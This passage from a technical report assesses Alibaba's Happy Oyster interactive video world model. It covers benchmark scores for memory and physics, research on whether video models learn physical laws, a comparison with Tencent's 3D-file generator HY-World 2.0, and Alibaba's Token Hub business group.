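To measure memory, the researchers turned the outward and return parts of each video into two sets of points in space. They checked whether buildings and other surfaces from the first set were still in the second, and whether new ones had appeared. This method doesn't require the camera to return to exactly the same position, so it partly separates forgetting from poor steering.

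Happy Oyster's memory score fell by 38% from the shortest sessions to the longest, close to the 37% average for all 12 models. Genie 3's fell by 23%. Happy Oyster's decline fits Si and colleagues' finding that details changed when the camera returned to a place. After a minute of wandering, a player can still steer without trouble, but landmarks may have changed when they go back.

*LongWM-Bench* includes 150 routes that return to earlier views, in sessions of up to three minutes. Happy Oyster scored 62.8 for similarity to the original view, fifth among the 11 models with a score. Nvidia's Lyra 2.0 and Cosmos 3 came first and second, with 79.8 and 79.3. But Cosmos 3 turned the camera correctly in only 24% of the relevant segments. A model can score well without memory if the camera never turns away from the original view, so Happy Oyster may have a better memory than Cosmos 3 despite its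 lower score.

Genie 3 has no memory score in this benchmark because its website stopped each session after 60 seconds. Happy Oyster has a score in every column, which suggests that its sessions ran longer. That would fit Alibaba's figure of "over one minute" for Adventure mode, although the table doesn't show how long each session lasted.

The longer sessions also revealed a problem with sudden jumps in the picture. Only 4% of Happy Oyster's *WBench* videos contained a detectable cut, but in *LongWM-Bench* it ranked tenth of 12 for continuity, with a score of 59.5. That score depends on the strongest sign of a cut anywhere in the video, so a single jump in three minutes can lower it considerably even if the rest of the video is smooth.

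### How competitors rate it

In their report on LingBot-World 2.0, Gao and colleagues compare their model with Happy Oyster in words and sample pictures but give no numerical scores. They rate Happy Oyster's session length as "minutes", its motion as "medium" and its range of semantic interaction (events and actions beyond navigation) as "few". They rate their own model as "hours (infinite)", "high" and "infinite".

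The claim about session length has some support from frames of an hour-long session. The rating for motion conflicts with later measurements in *LongWM-Bench*, where Happy Oyster scored 69.8 for motion and LingBot-World 2.0 scored 55.0.

Gao and colleagues also write that their model matches or exceeds the picture quality of the best closed systems. *WorldRoamBench* partly supports this claim, with a first-person vision score of 68.6 for LingBot-World 2.0 and 66.5 for Happy Oyster. The lead might be larger with the full LingBot system, because the *WorldRoamBench* researchers ran the model below its advertised 720p resolution. However, Happy Oyster had the higher MUSIQ score in *LongWM-Bench*, 63.9 to 60.4.

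The rating of "few" for semantic interaction is hard to reconcile with Directing mode, which accepts any written instruction. *Zing-1.0* (2026), the report on a system that combines a game engine with a video model, rates interactive video world models as a group and cites Happy Oyster as an example. It rates the group "high" for events that a user requests during play but "low" for adding new game mechanics. These ratings also come from a competitor and favour its own approach, but they are more plausible because they distinguish between showing a requested event and making a new rule work reliably.

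Newer models have probably overtaken Happy Oyster's April preview. Its five *WBench* scores average 76.9, compared with 78.2 for HY-World 1.5 and 73.9 for Genie 3. The October table in *World-in-Context* lists five newer models with averages from 79.4 to 81.6, including Token Hub's research model at 81.5. The table does not include Happy Oyster, so it is unclear whether version 1.0 scores as well as they do.

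### Directing mode and the newer actions

None of these benchmarks scored Directing mode. The *WorldRoamBench* commands cover only walking and looking around, so the action score does not measure version 1.0's newer actions, such as jumping and driving.

*WBench* does contain a suitable test for Directing mode, called event editing. Suppose the instruction is for rain to begin. An AI model looks at the resulting video and answers five yes-or-no questions:

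- Did the scene stay essentially unchanged?
- Did something like the requested event happen?
- Did the event reach a clear outcome?
- Were its details correct?
- Did anything unrelated appear?

Each desired answer earns one point, and the researchers convert the average to a scale of 0 to 100. They did not run this test on Happy Oyster, because they treated it as a keyboard-controlled model and tested only the nine models they controlled entirely through text. Alibaba's video generator Wan 2.7 scored highest, with 84.0. YUME 1.5, the only interactive world model among the nine, scored 57.8. These results give a rough idea of what a good or mediocre score would be, but they don't indicate how Happy Oyster would score.

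The comparison would not be entirely fair, since the conventional generators could take as long as they needed to make a new clip for each instruction, while Happy Oyster has to change a video that is already playing. *Precise Editing and Flexible Referencing for Interactable Worlds* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks focus on navigation and picture quality and do not test editing thoroughly. It introduces a more suitable benchmark, WBench-Editing, in which models receive several written instructions in succession while they generate one continuous video.

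Until someone publishes such a score for Happy Oyster, the evidence for Directing mode consists of demonstrations like the one by 量子位's reviewer, in which two people stopped arguing and hugged when instructed to. A proper test would repeat such instructions across many scenes, count the failures, and time the changes to find out whether a typed instruction takes effect almost immediately or only at the next four-second mark.

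## Whether a model trained on video learns physics

Happy Oyster failed about half of *WorldRoamBench*'s tests of walls, falls and collisions, although some launch coverage credited it with real physics. According to Outlook Business' *What Is Alibaba's Happy Oyster AI*, it generates videos that "simulate real-world physics". Alibaba Cloud made the more modest claim that training on long videos lets the model capture "complex physical state transitions", and gave no test results. Outlook Business also reports that Alibaba promised on its official blog that gravity, lighting and motion stay consistent in Directing mode, but that promise isn't in Alibaba Cloud's launch text. In June, 新智元 wrote that the model learns how objects are conserved and what an action leads to.

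A state transition is any change from one situation to the next, such as a glass on a table breaking into pieces. A model could capture many transitions like this one simply by training on many videos of breaking glasses. To simulate physics, it would also have to get the motion right in situations unlike those in its training videos.

### A ball rolling off a table

Suppose a ball rolls off a table 80 centimetres high at one metre per second. A physics engine stores the ball's mass, position and velocity. At every update, which covers a short time Δt, it computes:

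new downward speed = old downward speed + g · Δt

new height = old height − new downward speed · Δt

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. The ball lands after 0.4 seconds, and since its horizontal speed stays the same, it lands 40 centimetres from the table. The engine doesn't need the ball's mass to calculate the fall, but does need it to calculate what happens if the ball hits something. The same two lines work for a ball falling off a roof.

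A video model predicts frames that resemble the falling objects in its training videos, but it could still make a ball drop at a steady speed instead of speeding up.

| Time since leaving the table | Distance fallen, correct | Distance fallen, steady speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 5 cm | 20 cm |
| 0.2 s | 20 cm | 40 cm |
| 0.3 s | 44 cm | 59 cm |
| 0.4 s | 78 cm | 79 cm |

Both balls land in the same place at the same time, and at 24 frames a second the fall takes about ten frames, so a viewer could easily miss the difference. But the steady ball hits the floor with a downward speed of 2 metres per second instead of 4. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so three quarters of the energy the fall should have produced is missing.

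Ordinary training barely discourages this mistake. It penalises the difference between the predicted latent and the real one, with no term for energy. A small ball covers only a few positions in the latent, so an error there adds far less to the penalty than a floor with the wrong texture would.

Walls raise a similar problem, because a video model has only learned that people usually stop at them. It has also learned that holding the W key usually moves the view forward. If few of its training videos show collisions, the model can follow the second pattern and show the character walking through the wall.

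### What measurements of generated video show

The best-known evidence that video models imitate their training examples instead of learning physics comes from *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang et al., 2024), which trained video models on simulated two-dimensional mechanics. According to the summary in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath et al., 2026), larger models still failed outside the range of their training examples and copied the most similar example. On this account, a ball thrown faster than any in training would move at a speed seen in training.

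Physics-IQ, a benchmark that Motamed and colleagues introduced in 2025, compared each model's continuation of a real recording with what the camera had filmed. It covers more kinds of physics, but a low score can't be traced to the particular law the model broke.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, directly measured whether generated videos follow physical laws. They tested eight video generators, not including Happy Oyster, on 40 simple experiments. For each experiment, they gave every model an opening picture and a description, and made four videos. Software then tracked the objects in the videos. For free fall, it checked whether the distance fallen grew with the square of the time, as in the correct column above, which doesn't require knowing the scene's true scale.

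The total score for a video is:

score = 0.15 · coherence + 0.85 · physics

Coherence measures whether the objects stay identifiable and the motion stays continuous. If the coherence score is below 80 out of 100, the physics part counts as zero. The best model, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, averaged 57.76. The table shows four of the experiments, with separate scores for Wan 2.2, an open video generator from Alibaba.

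| Experiment | Lowest and highest model score | Wan 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Water levels in connected vessels | 93 to 99 | 93 |
| Free fall | 18 to 35 | 23 |
| Collision of two equal masses | 5 to 26 | 15 |
| Melting ice with a stone inside | 0 to 15 | 0 |

Every free-fall video passed the coherence check, yet the average score was only 26.61. Coherence contributed 12 to 15 points, so the average physics score must have been between 14 and 17 out of 100. Like the ball that falls at a steady speed, these videos looked convincing but got the physics wrong. The connected vessels were much easier, perhaps because the correct result is a still picture that a model can reproduce without getting any motion right.

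The measuring software seems sound, since animations that obeyed physical laws scored 97.53 for physics. It ranked pairs of generated videos the same way as a human reviewer only 52% of the time, but two human reviewers agreed only 57% of the time. People are apparently poor judges of physics in video, which helps explain why a demonstration can look persuasive.

### The best evidence for learned laws

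Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case against pure imitation in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*. They studied a lamp hanging from a ceiling that shakes in an earthquake. Before any extra training, none of six video models produced a normal swing in 60 test cases. The plain black background may have contributed to these failures, because Wan 2.2, one of the six, averaged 47 points on the four pendulum experiments in the *Last Exam*.

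The researchers then trained small add-ons to the models on 5,206 simulated videos, using the ordinary video objective with no added term for physics. The models received the ceiling's movement and generated the lamp's movement. Wan's average horizontal error was 18.7 millimetres, less than the width of one pixel. When the researchers changed the shaking halfway through, Wan's lamp responded accurately in 60 of 63 cases, so the model was not replaying stored videos.

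A more demanding test used a subtle property of pendulums, which is that wide swings take slightly longer than narrow ones. If T₀ is the duration of a very small swing and θ is the largest angle in radians, the duration is approximately:

T = T₀ · (1 + θ²/16)

Between 10 and 60 degrees, the exact increase is 7.1%. This effect accounted for only 0.74% of the squared movement in the training videos, so a model could have ignored it with almost no loss of accuracy. Five of the six models still reproduced it after receiving two seconds of correct video.

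The models also extrapolated beyond their training range. They had trained on pendulums with effective lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres, and the researchers tested them at 0.70 and 1.76 metres. A model that copied the nearest example would have been 14% to 17% off. Wan's median error was at most 6.3%, and its results always fell outside the training range in the right direction.

Broad earlier training was important for this. Two networks trained on the lamp videos without a pretrained video generator matched familiar cases more closely than Wan did. But when the scene contained three lamps, both networks merged them into one in the centre, where the lamp had been in every training video. All six pretrained models kept the lamps separate. This supports the argument that training on large, varied video collections gives a model something it can reuse in new situations.

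Most of the models, however, needed to see motion before they could continue it correctly. When they started from a single picture of a lamp held at 60 degrees, two of them left it hanging motionless. Only Wan reproduced the longer wide swings from one picture, and only in three of four sets of runs. A Happy Oyster world that opens on a picture of a ball in mid-air poses the same problem, because one picture doesn't show how fast the ball is moving.

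Collisions were also much harder than swinging. In another test, a block rocking on the floor should have lost some speed each time it struck the ground, but the generated block lost at most 31% of the correct amount. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because an impact is brief, whereas gravity acts throughout every swing.

### Physical quantities inside the network

Other researchers look for physics in the network's intermediate values instead of its finished videos. They train a probe, a simple formula that estimates a quantity such as speed from those values. If its estimates are accurate on new videos, the values contain information about that quantity.

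In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) rendered 200 simulated videos each of rolling, colliding and flying balls. They added noise to the videos, passed them through three open video models and probed the results. They reported accuracy as R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

The strength of gravity is a good test because a single picture doesn't show it. A probe could barely estimate it from one frame of the clean latent (R² of 0.07 to 0.12) but did much better with the network's values for the same frame (R² of 0.41 to 0.81), so the network had combined information from several frames. The information about gravity was concentrated in the 1% to 2% of positions around the ball.

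A probe could succeed by memorising its examples, a risk that *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) also discusses. When Kneifl and colleagues shuffled the correct answers between videos, their probes failed, which is evidence against memorisation. The researchers also changed the network's values to match a ball rolling right, and some balls that would have rolled left then rolled right. So the network uses at least the direction information when it generates video.

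Esmati and colleagues tested whether a network distinguishes possible events from impossible ones, such as an object that vanishes. A probe on the smallest model, a version of Wan with 1.3 billion parameters, classified 81.27% of videos correctly on average. Probes on the latents that enter the network were right only half the time, no better than chance, so the network constructs this information itself.

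These results show that video models store more than surface appearance. But encoding a ball's speed is different from encoding how that speed should change, and Kneifl and colleagues say that their probes read states, not the laws that connect them. Both teams also gave the networks complete videos in which the motion had already happened, so the results don't show that the networks can predict motion.

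It is unclear how much of this carries over to the fast models used for live play. When Esmati and colleagues traced a video back to noise in 20 steps instead of 100, the probe's accuracy fell from 82% to 57%. But Li and colleagues found that one to three generation steps produced more accurate lamp motion than four or more. Fewer steps therefore don't always make the physics less accurate, but neither team tested a distilled interactive model.

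### Interactive models compared with a physics engine

*WMEval* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sent the same actions to interactive world models and to the game engine Unity. It did not test Happy Oyster. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Unity, which has an interest in showing what engines do better than world models.

One test used videos of a billiards scene to estimate the balls' momentum and energy. The average error was 26.8% for Google's Project Genie and 23.3% for Matrix-Game 2.0. The same method gave an error of 4.9% on Unity's own video, so most of the error came from the models rather than the method.

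In another scene, a ball rolls into an object and knocks it over, setting off a row of falling pieces. An AI model that judged the videos detected the whole chain in 3 of Project Genie's 15 runs and 13 of Unity's 15. Yet 90% of its answers to questions about single stages of Project Genie's videos were correct. Each event looked reasonable, but it often failed to cause the next one.

Nobody has published comparable measurements for Happy Oyster. Of the 93 mechanics tests in *WorldRoamBench*, 58 are about passing through solid things and only nine are about gravity, so its scores indicate little about whether falling objects accelerate correctly. Version 1.0 has a jump command, so anyone with access could record jumps in front of a fixed background and measure the character's height frame by frame.

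### Simulation or imitation

Part of the disagreement is about what "simulate" means. Li and colleagues count a law as learned if the motion obeys it in new cases, whatever happens inside the network. By that standard, video models can learn some laws, and the claim that they only copy the nearest example is too strong. But the lamp experiment used thousands of videos of one carefully chosen system, and general video models without such training did badly even on falling objects.

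Happy Oyster probably has some of both abilities. Its mechanics scores are far above those of open models, so its training must have taught it something useful about solid objects. It still fails too often for "simulates real-world physics" to be a fair description. Alibaba's claim about state transitions is believable, mainly because it is much more modest.

### Film sketches, games and robot training

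For a film sketch, the physics only has to look right. A director testing a camera angle can ignore a ball that lands with too little energy, and can generate the shot again if an actor walks through a closed door. Lighting errors may be more of a nuisance. In the *WMEval* tests, shadows from different objects implied sun directions that differed by 59 to 98 degrees on average, depending on the model. Such errors would be acceptable in a sketch but could be a problem in a finished shot.

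A game's rules need to hold every time. If a wall stopped the player in 95% of attempts, someone who walked into 20 walls would have a 64% chance of getting through at least one. Players also look for such gaps. Happy Oyster is therefore better suited to exploring an idea for a game than to running one that depends on locked doors staying locked, unless a conventional program enforces the rules.

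Robot training is the most demanding use, and Alibaba Cloud's launch text doesn't list it. A robot's control program improves by repeating a task and keeping whatever succeeds. If a simulated gripper can lift a cup without touching it properly, the program may learn a movement that fails with a real cup. Gripping depends on contact, and the evidence for video models is weakest there.

Engineers also need to change physical properties, such as making the cup heavier without changing how it looks. In a physics engine, they can do this by changing one number. Li and colleagues gave their models numbers for the pendulum's length as well as a picture. When they changed the numbers in a way that should have altered the pendulum's natural period by 17%, the period implied by Wan's motion typically changed by only 0.31%. The numbers and pictures had always matched in training, so training did not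 require the model to learn what the numbers meant. To control the cup's weight, an engineer would need training videos in which identical-looking cups have different weights. Happy Oyster has no documented setting for weight.

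## Tencent's HY-World 2.0 and worlds built as 3D files

The Chinese technology company Tencent released HY-World 2.0 on 16 April 2026, the day Alibaba opened Happy Oyster to early testers. HY-World 2.0 turns a description, a picture or a set of photographs into a 3D scene and saves the scene as files. A game studio can load those files into its own engine, where a conventional program can enforce rules such as keeping a locked door locked.

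### Why the press paired the two releases

CnTechPost called both products "heavyweight 3D world generation models" and saw the shared date as a sign of growing competition. Happy Oyster gives users a video that responds to the controls, while HY-World 2.0 gives them 3D files to open in other software. The pairing is still understandable, because both products accept text and pictures, and both companies use the term "world model" and hope to attract game developers.

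Tencent's technical report *HY-World 2.0* (Team HY-World, 2026) makes the same distinction among the company's own products. It describes HY-World 1.0 and 2.0 as "offline" systems, which finish a scene before anyone enters it. HY-World 1.5, an "online" system that generates video in response to the player, is the closer counterpart to Happy Oyster.

Tencent also released less on 16 April than the headlines suggested. According to its model card, *HY-World 2.0* (2026), the first release contained the report, part of the code and the component that reconstructs real places. The panorama generator followed on 11 May, and the rest of the world-generation system on 18 May. Outsiders therefore had to wait a month before they could generate a complete world on their own machines. They still can't do this with Happy Oyster, which runs only on servers that Alibaba or its partners control.

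### How Gaussian splatting draws a picture

HY-World 2.0 stores its scenes as 3D Gaussian splats, the soft coloured blobs introduced earlier. Each blob has a position, a size along three axes, an orientation, a colour and an opacity. To draw a view, the renderer projects the blobs onto the screen, sorts them from near to far and mixes their colours at every pixel:

C = Σ c(i) · a(i) · Π (1 − a(j))

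The sum runs over all blobs i at that pixel, and the product runs over the blobs j that are nearer than i. C is the final colour of the pixel and c(i) is the colour of blob i. The opacity a(i) ranges from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid) and falls from the centre of a blob towards its edge. The product gives the share of blob i that the nearer blobs leave visible.

Suppose a player in a generated village looks at the edge of a red awning with a white wall behind it. At one pixel, the awning's blob has an opacity of 0.6 and the wall's blob has an opacity of 0.5:

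weight of the awning = 0.6

weight of the wall = 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2

The pixel is mostly red with some white. The remaining weight of 0.2 goes to whatever lies behind both blobs. If the player could look from the opposite side, the stored numbers would be the same, but the wall would come first, with a weight of 0.5, and the awning would get 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3.

This calculation needs no neural network, so an ordinary gaming computer can do it many times a second. Finding good values for the blobs is the hard part. The software starts with rough values, draws a view, compares it with a picture taken from the same position, and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference. It repeats this for many pictures. A camera can supply the pictures of a real village, but the system has to generate them for an invented one. Most of HY-World 2.0 is devoted to generating these pictures.

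### From one picture to a scene in four stages

| Stage | Component | Input | Output | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panorama generation | HY-Pano 2.0 | Text or one picture | A picture covering all directions | 15 s |
| Camera-path planning | WorldNav | The panorama | Up to 35 camera routes | 182 s |
| Expansion of views | WorldStereo 2.0 | The panorama, its estimated 3D shape and the routes | New pictures along the routes | 286 s |
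| Composition | WorldMirror 2.0 and splat fitting | All the pictures and their camera positions | A splat scene and a mesh | 229 s |

To turn a photograph into a panorama, HY-Pano 2.0 puts the photograph's latent and the panorama's noisy latent into one sequence, and attention between the two determines where the photograph belongs. HY-World 1.0 needed details such as the camera's focal length for this step, and many pictures lack them. The left and right edges of the panorama also have to meet, so the system lets the latent wrap around during generation and then blends the pixels at the join.

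The panorama shows the village from a single spot, so it leaves out the backs of the houses. WorldNav estimates the distance to every visible surface, which gives a rough 3D shape of the square. Qwen3-VL, an image-understanding model made by Alibaba, identifies landmarks, and other software marks the ground a camera could travel over. WorldNav then plans routes that start at the centre of the panorama. Some circle a landmark or lead to the farthest reachable point. Others give a view from above or lead to places where the rough shape has gaps.

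WorldStereo 2.0, which generates the new pictures, is a video diffusion model, so HY-World 2.0 depends on much the same technology as the video systems that Tencent contrasts it with. But WorldStereo 2.0 doesn't have to respond to a player in real time, and the routes are known in advance, so each frame can attend to later frames on its route as well as earlier ones. A live system can't allow this. WorldStereo 2.0 also generates widely spaced still pictures instead of continuous video. An ordinary video encoder merges neighbouring frames, which causes blur when the camera moves quickly, so WorldStereo 2.0 compresses each picture separately.

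If two routes pass the village bakery, it has to look the same from both. WorldStereo 2.0 uses two kinds of memory to keep such views consistent. The first draws the rough 3D shape from the new camera position to show where the walls stand. The second retrieves relevant earlier pictures and places each one beside the new frame it matches, so the network can copy details such as the bakery's sign. In Team HY-World's tests, adding both memories raised PSNR, a measure of how closely the output matches reference pictures, from 16.1 to 20.9 decibels. After further training and distillation to four denoising steps, it reached 21.8.

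The last stage has to fit all these pictures into one space. WorldMirror 2.0 estimates the depth of each picture, but the whole estimate may be too large or too small. The system corrects it with two numbers per picture:

D′ = γ · D + β

D is the estimated depth and D′ is the corrected depth. The software chooses γ and β so the surfaces line up with the rough shape from the panorama. In practice it applies the correction to inverse depth, which aligns nearby surfaces better. This step takes less than two minutes for 300 pictures. A competing method, video2world, needed about five hours per scene.

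The fitting starts with the corrected points as the first blobs. Team HY-World compared several versions on ten scenes. Six million blobs gave a match of 25.18 decibels but were slow to draw. Thinning them evenly to one million lowered the match to 24.50, because detailed areas lost as many blobs as plain ones. The final version starts from the thinned set and adds blobs where the picture needs detail, except in the sky, where stray blobs tend to appear. It also learns an on-off switch for each blob. In the awning example, switching off the awning's blob would raise the wall's weight from 0.2 to 0.5, and if the picture looked no worse, the software could delete the blob. The final version reached 25.02 decibels with 1.38 million blobs, 77% fewer than the original six million.

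Each blob has the same colour from every direction. The standard format lets the colour vary with the viewing angle, but Team HY-World dropped this option because it produced colour errors in new views. As a result, a glint on a wet cobblestone won't change properly as the player walks past. Blobs have no solid surface, so the system derives a simplified mesh from the finished scene, which a physics engine can use to stop a character at a wall.

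### Results, running time and hardware

The most informative test of the generated geometry started from one view of a real place. WorldStereo 2.0 generated further views, and the researchers compared the resulting 3D points with points reconstructed from many real photographs. Precision P is the share of generated points that lie close to a real one. Recall R is the share of real points that have a generated one nearby. The F1 score combines them:

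F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On the MipNeRF360 dataset, WorldStereo 2.0 had a precision of 43%, a recall of 65% and an average F1 score of 51%. The next-best system, FlashWorld, had an average F1 score of 43%. WorldStereo 2.0's precision means that more than half of its points were not close to a real surface, but this is less serious than it sounds because one view can't show what is behind a building. WorldStereo 2.0 also led on a second dataset, Tanks and Temples, but that result deserves less trust because two of the average F1 scores published for the dataset are higher than the mean of precision and recall, which is mathematically impossible.

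Team HY-World also compared the complete system with Marble 1.0, World Labs' closed generator of 3D scenes, as it stood on 30 March 2026. The team reports that Marble departed more from the input pictures and became blurred when the viewpoint changed a lot. The team, a competitor of World Labs, selected the sample pictures offered as evidence and gave no scores. The pictures show that HY-World 2.0 can match or beat Marble on some scenes, but not which is better overall.

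Generating a complete world takes 712 seconds (just under 12 minutes) on several Nvidia H20 data-centre GPUs, though the report doesn't say how many. Tencent lists about 80 billion parameters for the main version of HY-Pano 2.0 and 17 billion for WorldStereo 2.0. At two bytes per parameter, the panorama model alone would take up about 160 gigabytes, far more than a home computer's graphics card holds. Anyone may download the models, but few people can run the full version at home. The finished scene is much less demanding, and Tencent says a consumer GPU can display it in real time.

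### Copying a real place from photographs

WorldMirror 2.0 can also work by itself, on photographs or a video of a real village. In a single pass, it estimates the depth of each picture, the directions surfaces face, the camera positions and a set of splats. On four H20 GPUs, it processed 32 small pictures in 0.93 seconds and 256 in 17.5 seconds.

The main improvement over version 1.0 concerns sharper pictures. The network divides a picture into patches and numbers them. If it trains on pictures eight patches wide, it sees positions 0 to 7, and a picture twice as wide contains positions 8 to 15, which it has never met. Version 2.0 instead gives patch i in a row of N patches the position:

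x = (2i + 1) / N − 1

All positions now lie between −1 and 1, however many patches there are. On 7-Scenes, a dataset of real indoor scenes, doubling the width and height of the pictures raised version 1.0's average error from 0.043 to 0.079, but version 2.0's only from 0.033 to 0.037. At medium resolution, however, the new views rendered by version 2.0 matched real photographs less closely than those of version 1.0 (20.1 against 21.3 decibels).

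Happy Oyster has no documented way to reconstruct a real place. A user can start a world from a photograph of a real square, but the model invents whatever lies outside the frame. Someone planning a film shoot in that square needs a reconstruction made from photographs of every part that matters, because it can't recover a side of the town hall that no picture shows.

### One village, streamed or stored

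Tencent's table comparing 3D worlds with video worlds favors 3D in every row. The table is promotional, and some rows understate what video models can do. For example, it lists video models as having no 3D consistency, although Tencent's own HY-World 1.5 usually brought back the same place in SceneMemBench. A fairer way to compare the approaches is to imagine building a small playable village with each.

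In the stored village, the bakery is a set of blobs with fixed coordinates. If the player returns to the same spot after an hour, the renderer draws the same picture. Happy Oyster has to generate the bakery again and would probably change some details.

A player can stay in the stored village indefinitely (Tencent's table lists the playable duration of a 3D world as "unlimited"), but the village covers a limited area. It ends beyond the last generated view, and there may be nothing behind the bakery door if no camera route went through it. In Happy Oyster, a player can walk through the door and the model generates an interior as they enter.

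KrASIA's *Tencent's HY-World 2.0 moves AI beyond video into editable 3D worlds* reports that developers can export the model's scenes to Unity and Unreal. A designer can then add a fence, delete a cart or set where the player starts. Designers can use Happy Oyster's exported video only as a visual reference.

Even so, Tencent overstates by calling the scene "fully editable". The scene stores a bakery only as a group of blobs, not as a distinct object. To move the bakery, a designer has to select its blobs, shift them and fill the hole they leave. Its shadow would stay behind because it is part of the ground's colour. Such a scene is better suited to the uses KrASIA lists (map building, level prototyping and preparing assets) than to a finished game.

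Other generators avoid this problem by making separate objects. Yicai's *影眸科技发布世界生成模型Hyper3D WorldGen* (2026) describes a system that finds the main objects in a picture, builds a 3D model of each and then reconstructs their positions, sizes and relationships. A designer could then move the bakery as a unit. A studio could also add individual objects from a generator such as Tencent's Hy3D 3.6, which has more detailed geometry and better materials than its predecessor, according to TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy3D 3.6 for professional 3D asset generation* (2026).

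**Moving characters.** Happy Oyster can fill the square with people who walk and talk, and it is good at keeping the player's character in view. But it has no documented list of the village's residents, so a baker who leaves the picture may never return.

HY-World 2.0 provides the village but not the people in it. Tencent's display software, WorldLens, lets a player's character walk around, climb stairs and collide with walls. To add a baker who opens the shop each morning, a studio would have to provide the model, the animation and the program that controls the routine. This is more work, but the baker will reliably be there. Smoke and running water would also need separate effects, because the blobs don't move.

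In Directing mode, but not in Adventure mode, a Happy Oyster user can type that snow begins to fall, and the model can change the sky, the light and the roofs together. No benchmark has measured how long the snow stays on a roof after the camera moves away.

An engine can easily add falling snow to the stored village. Making the village look wintry is harder, because the blobs' colours include the sunlight from the original pictures. The designer would have to recolour the scene or take another 12 minutes to generate a winter version, which may not have the same houses. Streamed video is better at this task.

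**Cost per hour of play.** The cost has two parts:

cost per hour = cost of building the world / total hours played + cost of running it for an hour

Alibaba pays for a data-centre GPU for every hour that someone plays. A stored village needs data-centre GPU work only once, and the player's own computer then draws the scene. Suppose HY-World 2.0 uses eight GPUs and a streamed session uses one. Building the village takes 8 × 712 seconds, or about 1.6 GPU-hours, so streaming uses more GPU time after about 1.6 hours of play. If a thousand people play for ten hours each, streaming takes 10,000 GPU-hours and the stored village still takes about 1.6.

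Both GPU counts are assumptions, and the GPUs may differ in speed, but no realistic numbers would reverse the result for a popular game. But the calculation leaves out wages, and a studio would have to spend many hours turning an empty village into a game. For a five-minute demonstration of an idea, streaming would therefore probably be cheaper.

### Letting a program keep the state

In 2026, several research groups tried to combine the reliability of stored data with the flexibility of generated video. In their systems, a program keeps track of the world and a video model only draws it:

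next state = program(current state, action)

next picture ~ video model(earlier pictures, next state)

The program decides whether a door opens before the video model draws anything, whereas an ordinary interactive video model does both at once.

In *Code World Model*, Chen, Lin and Zhang (2026) give the program to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and revises software. In their example, a player kills the ruler of a city and leaves. The agent can write new rules for the succession and street patrols, and ordinary code then applies those rules many times a second, even while the city is out of sight. If the player returns much later, the program still has a record of what happened, whereas a retrieved picture would show the city before the news spread.

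The system first draws a "proxy", a crude video in which simple shapes mark the position of each person, vehicle and building. The video model, MiniMax-H3, then turns the proxy into a detailed video, guided by a text description and a picture of the intended style. It doesn't read the code. The proxy has a quarter of the final video's width and height, so it adds a sixteenth as many visual tokens. Chen and colleagues trained MiniMax-H3 to follow proxies using 5.6 hours of recorded gameplay. They also recorded the positions of objects and the camera during play, so they could produce a matching proxy for every frame.

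They decided against having the agent build a full 3D world because every new creature or object would need its own 3D model, animation and physics. A video model's training footage already includes many such things. The video model needs heavy computation for every frame, which they accept because they expect video models to become cheaper to run.

So far, Code World Model is a demonstration, not a playable product. A user plays in the crude world, and the system generates the detailed video afterwards, in overlapping windows of about five seconds. The evidence for precise control is sample videos without scores. The agent also started from existing game code, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that current agents can't reliably write very complex game mechanics from scratch.

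SeedLeap's Zing-1.0 applies the same idea to live play. Its engine, WorldKit, updates the world 60 times a second and sends a proxy to a streaming version of MiniMax-H3. In one example, two combine harvesters compete to cut the most wheat in 30 seconds. The engine divides the field into one-metre squares and awards each to the first machine that cuts it, so the score is based on a record that the lap counter in Heyn's bear race lacked. One recorded round ended with 291 square metres for the player and 187 for the computer-controlled opponent.

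In another example from *Zing-1.0*, a cat presses a button in a museum, which lowers a barrier and turns on a light. The cat walks through several other rooms, and when it returns, the barrier is still down and the light is still on. The engine records the barrier's position, so that is guaranteed to be right, but the video model has to redraw the wall beside it, so the exact pattern there may change. Separate reference pictures for the scene and the characters help keep their appearance consistent.

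The report on Zing-1.0 rates both generative 3D worlds and interactive video models "low" for adding new game mechanics, which is reasonable. HY-World 2.0 can generate a wall that stops the player, but someone still has to write the rule that a key opens a locked door. In Zing-1.0, a coding agent writes such rules when it builds the world.

Text requests during play go only to the video model and don't change the engine's record. If a player asks for a bridge across the village stream, the bridge may appear in the picture, but the engine's record will still have open water there. The crude proxy and the earlier video can also show the same object in different places. If the video model then follows the earlier video, the error can grow, and if it follows the proxy, the picture can visibly jump.

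Like streamed video, the hybrid also needs GPUs for as long as someone is playing. Zing-1.0 uses three data-centre GPUs for one player at 832 by 480 pixels. It reached 23.8 frames a second in a short session but only 20.4 in the longest one, too slow to keep up with a proxy that arrives at 24 frames a second.

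## What Alibaba wants to sell, and to whom

Alibaba formed Alibaba Token Hub (ATH), the business group that makes Happy Oyster, on 16 March 2026, a month before the product launched. A token is a small unit that an AI model processes, such as a piece of a word, and cloud companies usually charge for language models by the token. According to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Tightens AI Organization Further by Setting Up Token Foundry Unit*, Alibaba wants the group to create, deliver and apply tokens, and ranks it beside e-commerce and cloud services as a core business.

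### A group built mainly for office software

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, runs ATH himself. Caixin's *Alibaba Consolidates AI Efforts Into New Token Hub Unit* (2026) reported that ATH combines five units, and PYMNTS's *Alibaba Consolidates AI Divisions to Power the Agent Economy* describes what each one does. Tongyi Laboratory builds the models, and the MaaS unit ("model as a service", or renting out access to models) builds the technical infrastructure. Qwen makes a personal assistant, and Wukong makes a work platform for companies. Happy Oyster came from the fifth unit, AI Innovation, which tries out new applications.

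According to Reuters' *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI-focused business group* (2026), the group's stated focus is AI work platforms for companies. A playable video world is a side experiment for that business.

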